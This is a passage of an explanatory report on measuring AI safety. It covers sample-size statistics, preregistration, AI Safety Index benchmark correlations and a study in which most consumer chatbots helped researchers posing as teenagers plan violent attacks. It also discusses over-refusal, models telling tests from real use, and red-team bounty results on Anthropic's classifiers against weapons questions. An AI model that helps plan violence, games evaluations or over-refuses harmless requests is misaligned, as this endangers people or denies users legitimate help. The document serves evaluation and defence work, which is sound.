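The previous model is the easiest to compare against, because the developer, the records and most of the users stay the same. This comparison can show whether the product is improving, but a developer whose old model was very bad can improve a lot and still be worse than everyone else. Changes between the two periods, such as a new scam becoming popular, can also distort the comparison. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during the life of one ChatGPT model than from one model to the next. They caution that OpenAI was also updating system prompts during those periods.

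A hospital choosing a supplier needs to compare its product with a rival's. It should test the current versions of both at the same time, because developers have sometimes compared their models with competitors' outdated scores, as McCaslin and colleagues note. Even then, the hospital cannot tell what caused a difference between the products' records in real use from the records alone. Giving both products the same requests prevents differences between their users from affecting the comparison, but the result then measures behaviour on those requests, not harm in use.

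Comparing a model with and without its safeguards isolates the effect of the safeguards, but usually only the developer can arrange this. The comparison cannot show whether the protected product is safe enough, since a filter that stops 90% of the harm from a very dangerous model may leave more harm than an older model caused with no filter. It also misses displacement, in which a blocked scammer moves to another chatbot.

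A regulator deciding whether to allow a product at all would want to compare outcomes with and without it. For weapons, researchers approximate this comparison with an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others with ordinary tools such as internet search. The trial can measure how much the model helps the participants, but not how many people with bad intentions would use the model.

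Driverless cars have better data for this comparison, because human drivers provide a baseline. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes a study that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars, with no human driver, with estimated human crash rates. The paper stresses that counting miles is not enough, because the comparison also has to match the places, road types and driving conditions. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), which compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hailing drivers, shows how hard this is. The human drivers were younger and more often male than the city's drivers as a whole, and they worked longer hours, all of which made them riskier. The driverless cars drove at night, when traffic was easier. Both differences made the cars look safer by comparison, while gaps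 in the human crash data probably made them look less safe.

These are confounders, meaning other differences between the things compared that could produce the result. Four matter most for AI products:

- Users differ. A chatbot popular with programmers will receive more requests about hacking than one popular with schoolchildren.
- Capability differs. A model that writes badly will produce few convincing scams, however careless its developer.
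- Price affects who comes. A free app lets a banned swindler return with a new account at no cost, while a subscription may put some of them off.
- Reporting differs. A developer that searches its records thoroughly will find more failures than one that barely looks, and journalists write more about famous products.

An evaluator can reduce the first and third problems by comparing only free users in the same country who are doing similar tasks. Using the same grader for every product reduces much of the fourth. Capability is harder to handle because it affects both how often a product fails and how much a failure matters. The evaluator should therefore measure it separately and report it next to the misbehaviour rate.

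### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose that an evaluator reads 100,000 conversations and finds no failures. The true rate could still be above zero. If each conversation has a chance p of failure and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing none in N conversations is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the clean result leaves reasonably plausible:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N

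Statisticians call this the rule of three, because −ln 0.05 is very close to 3. For 100,000 conversations without a failure, the 95% upper bound is about 3 failures per 100,000. At that rate, a product with 10 million conversations a day would fail about 300 times a day. Small tests rule out much less. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates that an AI agent that completes ten tasks without a failure could still have a true failure rate of 25.9%.

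The bound is reliable only if the search for failures was thorough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to check how thoroughly a study looked for side effects before accepting a count of zero. If Alder's grader misses half of all fraudulent messages, 100,000 conversations with no detected fraud are consistent with a true rate as high as 6 per 100,000. The bound also applies only to conversations like those in the sample.

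Comparing two products takes far more data than putting an upper bound on one. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size, which they call 80% power. *Statistical primer* gives a general formula for comparing two proportions. When both rates are small, it reduces to:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.842)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

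In this formula, n is the number of conversations needed from each product, and p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The numbers in the first bracket come from the 5% and 80% standards, and the first term is about 7.85. The table applies the formula to several pairs of rates.

| Failures per 100,000 conversations | Conversations needed from each product |
|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 2.4 million |
| 20 against 40 | 118,000 |
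| 32 against 40 | 883,000 |
| 500 against 1,000 | 4,700 |

In each of the three rows where one rate is double the other, the evaluator should expect about 24 failures from the better product and 47 from the worse one. The rarer the failures, the more conversations it takes to collect that many. Smaller improvements also take more data to detect, and a cut of one-fifth in the failure rate takes more than seven times as much as a cut of one-half. The rates in the first three rows are realistic, since Williams and colleagues found that different kinds of prohibited content appeared in ChatGPT at rates from under 1 to about 110 per 100,000 replies.

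AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has only 520 items. Kaur calculates that it has a 22.6% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, so a developer that had made this improvement would usually get an inconclusive result. AdvBench is more useful for checking a single model, because 520 responses without a failure would indicate a failure rate below 0.57%.

Gan (2025) explains in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* that the usual standards treat a false alarm as worse than a missed difference. In safety work, missing a danger may be worse. Raising the power to 90% would increase the number of conversations needed from 118,000 to about 158,000.

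Conversations are also not fully independent, because one scammer may account for many of them. A standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of conversations per user and ρ measures how similar one user's conversations are. With ten conversations per user and a ρ of 0.1, the evaluator needs 1.9 times as many conversations, or about 224,000 instead of the 118,000 given by the simple formula.

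For the rarest and worst harms, even the largest practical sample may be too small. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that showing how reliably driverless cars avoid deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and in some cases hundreds of billions. They concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate this before the cars went on sale. Similarly, a developer that wants to show that its chatbot helps with a terrorist attack less than once in a billion conversations will need other evidence.

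### Why the prediction has to come first

In preregistration, the evaluator publicly records the hypothesis, methods and planned analysis before collecting the data, rather than only naming which test results will be published. Otherwise, they could pick the harm, time window or grader that gives the preferred answer, perhaps in good faith, since almost any choice can seem reasonable afterwards. *Reproducibility* (2025) calls an explanation formed after seeing the data a "postdiction" and warns that presenting it as a prediction makes people too confident in it.

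Suppose Alder 5 is as risky as Alder 4, and Alder compares them on 20 unrelated kinds of harm. Each comparison has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant improvement by luck, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. Alder could then truthfully report a statistically significant improvement on that harm, even though the new model is no safer. Checking the results every week and stopping as soon as they look good also makes a false improvement more likely.

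AI experiments make it more tempting to try different setups until one gives the desired result, because another run costs so little. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, a human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull one's estimates towards it. The study tried 2,430 combinations of model, wording, question and analysis. Depending on the combination, a researcher could have reported strong anchoring, none, or the opposite effect. Vaccaro therefore wants researchers to preregister the exact model version, the full prompts, the statistical test and the rule for discarding unusable responses. Vaccaro also wants them to report how many versions of the prompt they tried beforehand, because they may have kept the one that gave the result they wanted.

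An evaluator can still explore the data after registering a prediction, as long as the write-up labels anything found that way as a new hypothesis to test on fresh data. If the plan has to change, for instance because Alder withdraws the app halfway through, the evaluator should keep the original plan public and explain the change.

A developer can still register a prediction that is easy to meet. Alder may already know that Alder 4 was unusually bad at refusing requests to help with fraud and that almost any successor would beat it. A hospital can avoid this by writing its own prediction about the failures it cares about and having every supplier agree to it before the trial begins.

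## Comparing developers on the same tests

A hospital that cannot run its own trial can start from published comparisons. Some comparisons grade what developers do and disclose, while others send the same requests to every developer's model. If developers with better practices also had better-behaved models, a customer could use the practices, which are easier to look up, as a guide to the behaviour.

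### How the AI Safety Index works

The AI Safety Index mainly compares companies' practices. For the Summer 2026 edition, staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. They grouped 37 indicators into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains closest to their expertise.

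The institute converts the letter grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores. Anthropic had the highest score at 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32). The other five scored below 0.9.

Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers therefore cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. This makes small gaps, such as Z.ai's 0.01 lead over Alibaba, weak evidence of a real difference between developers.

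The institute acknowledges that relying on published material makes it hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. It also acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered its 35-question survey and took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps a company's grade because it gives reviewers more to credit and is one of the 37 indicators.

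### Do better practices go with better test scores?

The index also reports the companies' results on four collections of benchmarks, so readers can check whether the grades for practices agree with the models' behaviour. The overall grade is unsuitable for this comparison because it includes the benchmark results. These results make up four of the nine indicators for current harms, and that domain counts for a sixth of the overall score. A company with good benchmark results would therefore tend to get a better overall grade even if its practices had no effect on its models.

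The Safety Frameworks grade is a better choice because it concerns published policies. Reviewers judged how each company identifies risks, sets thresholds, responds when a model reaches them, and decides who is in charge. The grade is still not fully independent of the benchmarks, since the reviewers also had the benchmark results.

Three of the benchmark collections show clear differences between companies:

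- HELM Safety, from Stanford University, averages five tests. In four of them, AI judges score the model's answers, mostly to harmful requests. The other, BBQ, uses multiple-choice questions to check for social stereotyping.
- AIR-Bench 2024 contains 5,694 requests in 314 risk categories taken from government regulations and company policies. The score is the share that the model refuses.
- The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, averages six measures, including how often an agent gives in to malicious instructions, how readily a model lies under pressure and how overconfident it is. Lower scores are better.

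Meta drops out of the comparison because the index has no benchmark results for its Muse Spark model. These are the figures for the other eight:

| Company | Safety Frameworks grade | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | Center for AI Safety average (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | 0.96 | 0.86 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 0.97 | 0.93 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 0.87 | 0.77 | 57.7 |
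| xAI | D | 0.87 | 0.77 | 47.1 |
| Alibaba | D− | 0.98 | 0.86 | 56.3 |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.81 | 0.94 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.80 | 0.78 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | F | 0.67 | 0.40 | 69.3 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Calculating it for HELM Safety starts with ranking the eight companies on both measures, giving tied companies the average of the places they share. The next steps are to subtract the average rank, 4.5, from every rank and multiply each company's two differences together.

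| Company | Framework rank | HELM Safety rank | Product of the differences from 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 3 | 5.25 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 6.25 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4.5 | 0 |
| xAI | 4 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 5.5 | 1 | −3.5 |
| Z.ai | 5.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek | 7.5 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Mistral | 7.5 | 8 | 10.5 |

The products add up to 27.5. The squared differences add up to 41 for the framework ranks and 41.5 for the HELM Safety ranks, so the correlation is:

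27.5 / √(41 × 41.5) ≈ 0.67

The same method gives 0.32 for AIR-Bench, 0.84 for the Center for AI Safety average, and 0.58 for TrustLLM, the fourth collection. But seven of the eight companies score between 0.57 and 0.62 on TrustLLM, so their order there means little.

All four correlations are positive, a mildly encouraging sign that safety frameworks are informative. But with only eight companies, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the Center for AI Safety result does. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.67 runs from about −0.1 to above 0.9. Testing four collections also raises the chance that at least one reaches significance by luck above 5%.

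### How fragile the correlations are

Small faults in the data can change these numbers greatly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on BBQ, where each question has three possible answers and even random guessing would score about 0.33. The scorer accepts only exact matches, so Gemini probably gave its answers in a format the scorer did not recognise.

The index leaves BBQ out of Gemini's HELM Safety average (0.87) but includes it in the other companies' averages. Counting Gemini's BBQ score of zero would lower its average to 0.70 and reduce the correlation between HELM Safety averages and framework grades from 0.67 to 0.48. Leaving BBQ out for every company seems fairer, because Mistral's BBQ score of 0.14 is also worse than guessing. The correlation would then be 0.45.

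Gemini's AIR-Bench results contain another error. Its average is given as 0.77, which is lower than all four of the main risk area scores being averaged (0.81 to 0.85). If the four area scores are right, the correlation for AIR-Bench rises from 0.32 to 0.44.

The one significant result is also sensitive to a missing score. Alibaba has no score for agents' resistance to attack, one of the Center for AI Safety's six measures, on which most companies did badly. Dropping that measure for every company lowers the correlation from 0.84 to 0.70, which is no longer significant. Assuming instead that Alibaba did as badly on it as Z.ai raises the correlation to 0.90.

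Waiting for more companies will not solve the problem, because the index covers nine developers and an evaluator would need about 29 for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. An evaluator might learn more by following the same companies through successive editions and checking whether a company's test results improve after its framework does. The institute keeps its indicators largely stable between editions, which would help, but the models change every time.

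A strong correlation would also be hard to interpret. A rich company can afford both a policy team to write a good framework and a large staff to train its models to refuse, so the framework might have no effect on the models. A hospital could still use the framework grade to predict how a product behaves, but it doesn't need the grade to predict benchmark scores it can already see. The grade is useful only if it predicts something the benchmarks miss, and the eight pairs of numbers from the index cannot show that.

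### Alibaba and Z.ai

Alibaba is the main exception to the pattern. It has the highest HELM Safety score, 0.98, but a D− for its framework. The correlation across the other seven companies is 0.95.

Alibaba's low grade mostly reflects its lack of a published safety framework, though reviewers raised the grade a little because the company has dedicated safety teams. Alibaba has less reason to write a framework than an American company does, because Chinese regulations already require security assessments before launch and specify what models should refuse. The institute suggests that these regulations may partly explain why Chinese companies make so few voluntary commitments.

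Regulation cannot fully explain Alibaba's high score, though, because DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese companies too and scored only 0.80 and 0.81. Alibaba may have put more work into refusals. The requests in HELM Safety are public, so Alibaba may also have trained its model on similar ones. The same model did almost as badly as possible on the Center for AI Safety's test of hazardous virology questions, so it is not cautious in every area.

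Z.ai's model, GLM 5.1, came first on AIR-Bench with 0.94. AIR-Bench contains only requests that a model should refuse, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. XSTest, which is part of HELM Safety, also includes harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to kill a computer process. GLM 5.1 scored 0.46 on it, by far the lowest of the eight. Over-refusal, or declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, could explain that score. But GLM 5.1 also did worse than most of its rivals on two HELM Safety tests made up of harmful requests, which an overcautious model should find easy. Determining whether over-refusal is the cause requires looking at the model's individual answers rather than its average scores.

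### Whether the benchmarks measure safety

The benchmarks also give different results. Across the eight companies, the correlation is 0.47 between HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, 0.59 between AIR-Bench and the Center for AI Safety average, and 0.66 between that average and HELM Safety. Some difference is reasonable, because the Center for AI Safety tests honesty and overconfidence as well as refusals. But a customer who wanted the safest model would choose Alibaba, Z.ai or Anthropic depending on the benchmark they used.

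Comparing developers on the same tests raises a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the property it is named after. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) used HELM Safety results for 81 models to examine whether the benchmark measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of the four relevant tests, the models passed between 92% and 94% of items on average, so those tests barely distinguished between them. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, separated the models well.

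They then applied a method from educational testing, called item response theory, to HarmBench. In its basic form, the chance that a model passes an item is:

P(pass) = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's tendency to refuse, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If HarmBench measured only one tendency, a single θ for each model should predict that model's results about as well as several θs would.

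To check, Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. The best version with one θ gave the true outcomes a typical probability of 72%, and a version with three gave them 77%. The three values covered direct harmful requests, harmful requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The copyright items differed most from the rest, probably because reproducing a song depends largely on whether the model has memorised it. Without those items, separating direct from contextual requests still raised the typical probability, but only from about 75% to 76%. HarmBench therefore seems to measure at least two things, and the evidence for a third is weaker.

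This can distort comparisons between developers. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar overall HarmBench ability, the two companies' results differed on 13 of the 398 items by more than chance would explain. When Stewart and colleagues instead matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one of those differences remained. So two companies' models can get similar total scores but be good at refusing different kinds of requests. Stewart and colleagues caution that the finer matching could also hide real differences, and that they had only 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. Google, which competes with both companies, funded the audit and employs three of its eight authors, but the code and data are public.

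### The judge matters as much as the questions

An AI judge usually scores the thousands of answers that a benchmark collects, following written instructions, and the choice of judge and instructions can change the result a great deal. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested this with five popular benchmarks whose harm categories all come from AI companies' usage policies. They gave every benchmark's requests to 13 open models, recorded one answer to each, and scored every answer with all five benchmarks' scorers.

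On requests from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of the answers unsafe, while four other scorers marked between 12% and 45% of the same answers unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as a failure. The JailbreakBench scorer, which has the strictest evidence standard of the other four, checks for specific harmful details.

Across all five benchmarks, a model's unsafe rate varied by about 16 percentage points when the scorer changed and by about 10 when the requests changed (median standard deviations). Changing the scorer had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive. Both effects are much larger than the 0.01 gaps between Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic on HELM Safety.

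The scorers disagreed most about borderline answers. Some counted it as unsafe to explain how a data breach can expose private information, while others objected only to usable instructions. They also disagreed about refusals that went on to explain the topic, and about how much weight to give a user's stated intention. Reasonable people could disagree about these cases too, so using a better scorer would not remove the problem.

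Rankings were fairly steady at the extremes. Gemma 2, one of Google's small models, always finished among the three safest, and two models deliberately altered not to refuse requests always finished among the four least safe. In the middle, a model adapted for finance ranged over nine places depending on the requests and scorer. Customers can therefore rely on a benchmark to identify a model with no safety training, but not for the choice they usually face, which is between two reasonably safe models.

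Agreement also varied by type of harm. The average correlation between benchmarks' rankings was about 0.85 for fraud and adult content, but 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. A bank worried about fraud can get some use from a published ranking, but a hospital worried about patient privacy should probably write its own test. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched the categories by name, so some of the disagreement may arise because a label such as "privacy" covers different things in different benchmarks. They also tested only small open models, none of which appears in the index, and larger commercial models could behave more consistently.

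Differences in general ability may also distort the comparison. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, which found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's overall ability. On such a benchmark, a developer can look more careful by building a more capable model, even though capability can make the remaining failures more harmful. The Center for AI Safety chose its measures partly because they correlate little with general ability, which is a good reason to prefer them. They may also give a better idea of how much the developers' safety work contributes.

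### What the benchmarks leave out

Even a perfectly valid benchmark would cover only the failures its designers thought of. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test only for known risks with fixed triggers, such as a standard list of jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new versions of familiar problems, and only two look for failures nobody has anticipated. Only 72 state which risks they leave out, so customers usually have to work out the gaps themselves.

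The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, also warns that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how a system behaves in real use. Conversations with real users are longer and less focused than test prompts, and some models can distinguish tests from real use. The developer may also have changed the product since the tests. The index's benchmark results date from May 2026 and cover models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced as their leading models.

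The index's reviewers were sceptical of its benchmarks. One described passing them as "basic functionality", and several pointed out that companies with strong scores had still released products involved in serious harm. This is partly why xAI got an F for current harms despite a respectable 0.87 on HELM Safety. The institute advises readers to treat benchmark performance as a minimum standard. Readers have good reason to avoid a product with a very low score, but only weak reason to choose one because its score is high.

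### Testing the apps people use

The benchmarks above mostly test models, while the public uses apps with their own system prompts and filters. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test whether ten consumer chatbots would help someone plan a violent attack, and published the results in *Killer Apps* (March 2026).

According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys to test Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Replika, Character.AI, Perplexity, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI. They used 18 scenarios, including school shootings, bombings of religious sites and assassinations. In each, they first gave the chatbot reasons for concern, such as racist remarks or signs of a grudge, then asked about places to attack and weapons to use. The tests ran in November and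 December 2025 and produced 720 responses.

Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Claude refused in 68% of its responses, and My AI was the only other chatbot to refuse more than half the time. The researchers separately counted how often each chatbot discouraged the user, by recognising the violent intent and warning the user about it. Claude did this in 76% of its responses and was the only chatbot to do it consistently, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. A chatbot can warn a user and still answer the question, so the rates of refusal and discouragement can differ.

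Each chatbot gave 72 responses, and Claude's 68% corresponds to 49 refusals. If all 72 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be:

0.68 ± 1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 / 72) = 0.68 ± 0.11

Claude's true refusal rate in conversations like these would then be between 57% and 79%. But the 72 responses include four from each of 18 scenarios, and those four are unlikely to be independent, a problem statisticians call clustering. A chatbot that refuses one question about a school-shooting scenario will probably refuse the others about it too.

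The correction for repeat users, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, also works here, with m as the number of responses per scenario and ρ as their similarity. With four responses per scenario and a ρ of 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so the 72 responses carry about as much information as 29 independent ones. The interval widens to between 51% and 85%. In the worst case, all four responses in a scenario are always the same, which leaves only 18 independent observations and an interval from 47% to 90%.

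Even then, chance cannot explain the gap between Claude and Perplexity. By the rule of three, Perplexity's true refusal rate is probably below about 4%, or below about 17% if there are only 18 independent observations. Chance could more easily explain the gap between Claude and My AI. Since every chatbot faced the same scenarios, the best way to compare two of them is scenario by scenario, which removes the effect of some scenarios being more obviously alarming than others.

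The study has other weaknesses that reading more responses would not fix. Gizmodo found the results alarming but thought the study limited in scope and statistical rigour. Campaigners wrote the scenarios and may have chosen ones that would produce a shocking headline. All the scenarios concern violence, so Claude's good result is weak evidence about whether it would help with fraud. The results are also a year old, and these products change every few months.

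The strongest objection is that much of the information the chatbots gave, such as maps, may not count as help because anyone with a search engine can find it. When Florida's attorney general claimed that ChatGPT had given significant advice to the gunman in a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI similarly replied that the chatbot had given factual answers that were widely available from public sources.

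If OpenAI is right about that, the study may greatly overstate the harm these chatbots do, but it would still show how they behave. A chatbot that gives a map of a school to a boy who has just talked about shooting people has missed something most adults would notice, and Claude's results show that a commercial product can do better. An uplift trial could measure the extra help directly.

The study also lacked a comparison with harmless users. A chatbot could score well by refusing every question about weapons or school buildings, including those from hunters and parents. A repeat of the study should also ask the same questions in conversations with no sign of violence and count the refusals. The difference between the two refusal rates would show whether a chatbot responds to signs that a user is dangerous or refuses because of the subject alone.

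## Testing whether cautious design choices reduce risk

"Killer Apps" found that Claude refused far more often than Perplexity but could not explain why. The two products have different models, training, system prompts and filters, and any of these could be responsible. Testing one product with and without a particular safeguard avoids this problem.

### Mechanisms and tests

Each of the main conservative choices should lower risk by a different route, so each needs its own test.

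| Choice | How it should lower risk | Most direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model itself declines harmful requests | Send the same requests to the model before and after the training |
| Input and output classifiers | A separate system stops requests and answers that the model would let through | Measure how hard attackers have to work with the classifiers on and off |
| Restricted or staged release | Fewer people can use the product, and the developer can vet them | Compare signs of harm before and after access widens |
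| Withheld weights | Outsiders cannot retrain the model or run it without filters | Measure what it costs to strip the safeguards from a comparable open model |
| Account monitoring | The developer finds harmful users and bans them | Compare harm before and after monitoring begins, and trace where banned users go |

The cheapest of these tests is usually to send a model the same requests with and without a safeguard. This measures only the model's behaviour, and a fixed list of requests understates what a determined person can get out of the model, so evaluators also measure the hours, attempts or money an attacker needs to defeat the safeguard.

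Measuring harm takes data from real use, such as confirmed scams. Suppose a developer switches on a fraud filter in some countries only. Confirmed scams there fall from 50 to 30 per million users, while in the other countries they fall from 50 to 45. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the filter with preventing 20 scams per million users, but about 5 of those would probably have disappeared anyway. A better estimate subtracts the change in the countries without the filter:

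(50 − 30) − (50 − 45) = 15

Even this comparison could overstate the filter's benefit, because some of the blocked scammers may open accounts in the other countries and raise the count there. The method also works only for harms common enough to count, so it can't measure the risk from biological weapons.

### Results before and after mitigation

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should report tests of their models from both before and after they add safeguards, which safety researchers call mitigations. The first test estimates what a model could help someone do if every safeguard failed, and the second measures what users can actually get from it.

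A low rate of harmful answers after mitigation may mean that the safeguards work, or that the model lacks the knowledge to be dangerous. If the model lacks the knowledge, the developer has no evidence that the same safeguards will hold when its next model has more. A result from before mitigation, on its own, doesn't show whether the safeguards have any effect.

Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry from questions too bland to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

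| Model | Correct on chemistry questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 45% | below 15% |

A jailbreak or a theft of weights would matter more for o1 than for Gemini because o1 had much more chemistry knowledge. Compliance alone doesn't show this difference, since o1, Claude and Gemini look equally safe on that measure. Chemistry knowledge alone makes o1 look as dangerous as GPT-4o, which complied more than three times as often. Bowen and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and chose their cut-offs for "high" knowledge and compliance arbitrarily. The models are also long out of date, but the argument still applies to new ones.

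A comparison of the companies' own reports showed that OpenAI had published safety results from both before and after mitigation for o1. Anthropic had published only results from before mitigation for Claude 3.5, and Google had published only results from after mitigation for Gemini 1.5. DeepSeek had published no safety evaluation for R1.

Refusals can also distort a test of a model's knowledge. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on its tests of pathology and molecular biology. If a grader marks refusals as wrong answers, a capable model gets a low score, which its developer could cite as evidence that the model is harmless. SecureBio corrects its scores for refusals, and readers should check that a developer has done the same.

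### Which models refuse dangerous virology questions

One measure in the AI Safety Index isolates a single cautious choice, refusing certain virology questions. The Center for AI Safety asked each company's model expert-level questions that specialists had marked as ones a model should refuse. The Future of Life Institute defines the score as the refusal rate but also lists it among the scores where lower is better, which is a contradiction because a higher refusal rate is better on these questions.

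The virology score almost certainly counts the questions a model did *not* refuse. Anthropic's average of 34.8 across the six measures is correct only if its virology score is included unchanged, and a high number is bad on the other five measures. Mistral's model has the worst possible virology score, 100, but it refused fewer requests than any other model on AIR-Bench, so it probably didn't refuse every virology question.

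On that reading, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (42.3) and xAI's Grok 4.3 (43.9) each refused more than half of the questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (84.0) refused 16%. The models from Google, Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral scored between 98.4 and 100, so they refused almost none.

xAI has a failing overall grade in the index, yet it nearly matches the top-graded company on this choice. Google has the third-best overall grade, and its model refused about one question in 200. A customer who cared about this particular danger would therefore have been misled by the overall grades. One plausible reason is that a company can add a single safeguard without a good safety framework, a whistleblowing policy or any of the other things that the index rewards.

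The scores are still a weak guide to the risk from each product. Testers scored the models only after mitigation, so the results cannot separate the effect of refusal training from other differences between the models. A refusal also prevents less harm when the model would otherwise have given a poor answer. If the testers used the models without the filters that run in the companies' apps, the scores could overstate how permissive some of the apps are.

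### Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results on one safeguard. In January 2025, its researchers described a system of two classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers*. One checked the user's request and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it. Both were trained on examples that an AI system wrote by following a "constitution", a list of what the classifiers should allow and block. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that this first system refused 0.38% of real traffic and required 23% more computing, and that both effects limited its use in products.

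Cunningham and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, made three changes:

- A single classifier now judges the answer together with the request that produced it.
- A cheap first stage screens everything and passes only suspicious conversations to a more expensive classifier.
- The first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the main model produces anyway as it writes, so it costs almost nothing to run.

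In the final system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which decided whether to block by weighting both scores nearly equally.

To test each version, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a way to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An AI grader checked each answer against a list of points that a dangerous answer would cover. Cunningham and colleagues counted a failure as high-risk if one attack worked on more than five of the eight questions, getting at least half as much detail on each as an unprotected model gives.

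| System | High-risk failures found | Attempts | Failures per million attempts | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

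The fall in cost is large and convincing. The evidence that the newest system is harder to defeat is much weaker, because it rests on one failure against 13. Even if the newest and oldest systems were equally strong, the newest would have had at most one failure about 15% of the time, given how many attempts each received. The systems also protected different models during the tests, and Anthropic changed the questions and the prizes partway through the series.

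The size of the reduction in refusals depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues emphasise the drop from 0.38% to 0.05%, but their own version of the previous generation had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The newest system cut refusals by about a third compared with that version, and it refused slightly more than the two-stage system without a probe.

By at least some measures, attackers needed more time as the systems improved. Four attacks on the previous generation got answers to all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model, and took an average of 27 hours' work. Nobody in the programme managed this against the newest system in about 1,700 hours of combined effort. They found one high-risk failure in that system, which took 30 hours to find.

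Getting past a classifier can also make the model less useful. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of very hard science questions, but it scored 32.3% and 49% under two techniques that attackers had used against the older classifiers. Some attackers would therefore get worse help than the model could give. Cunningham and colleagues find this only partly reassuring, because the gap between the two scores suggests that other techniques may reduce the model's abilities less.

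### What red teaming can and cannot show

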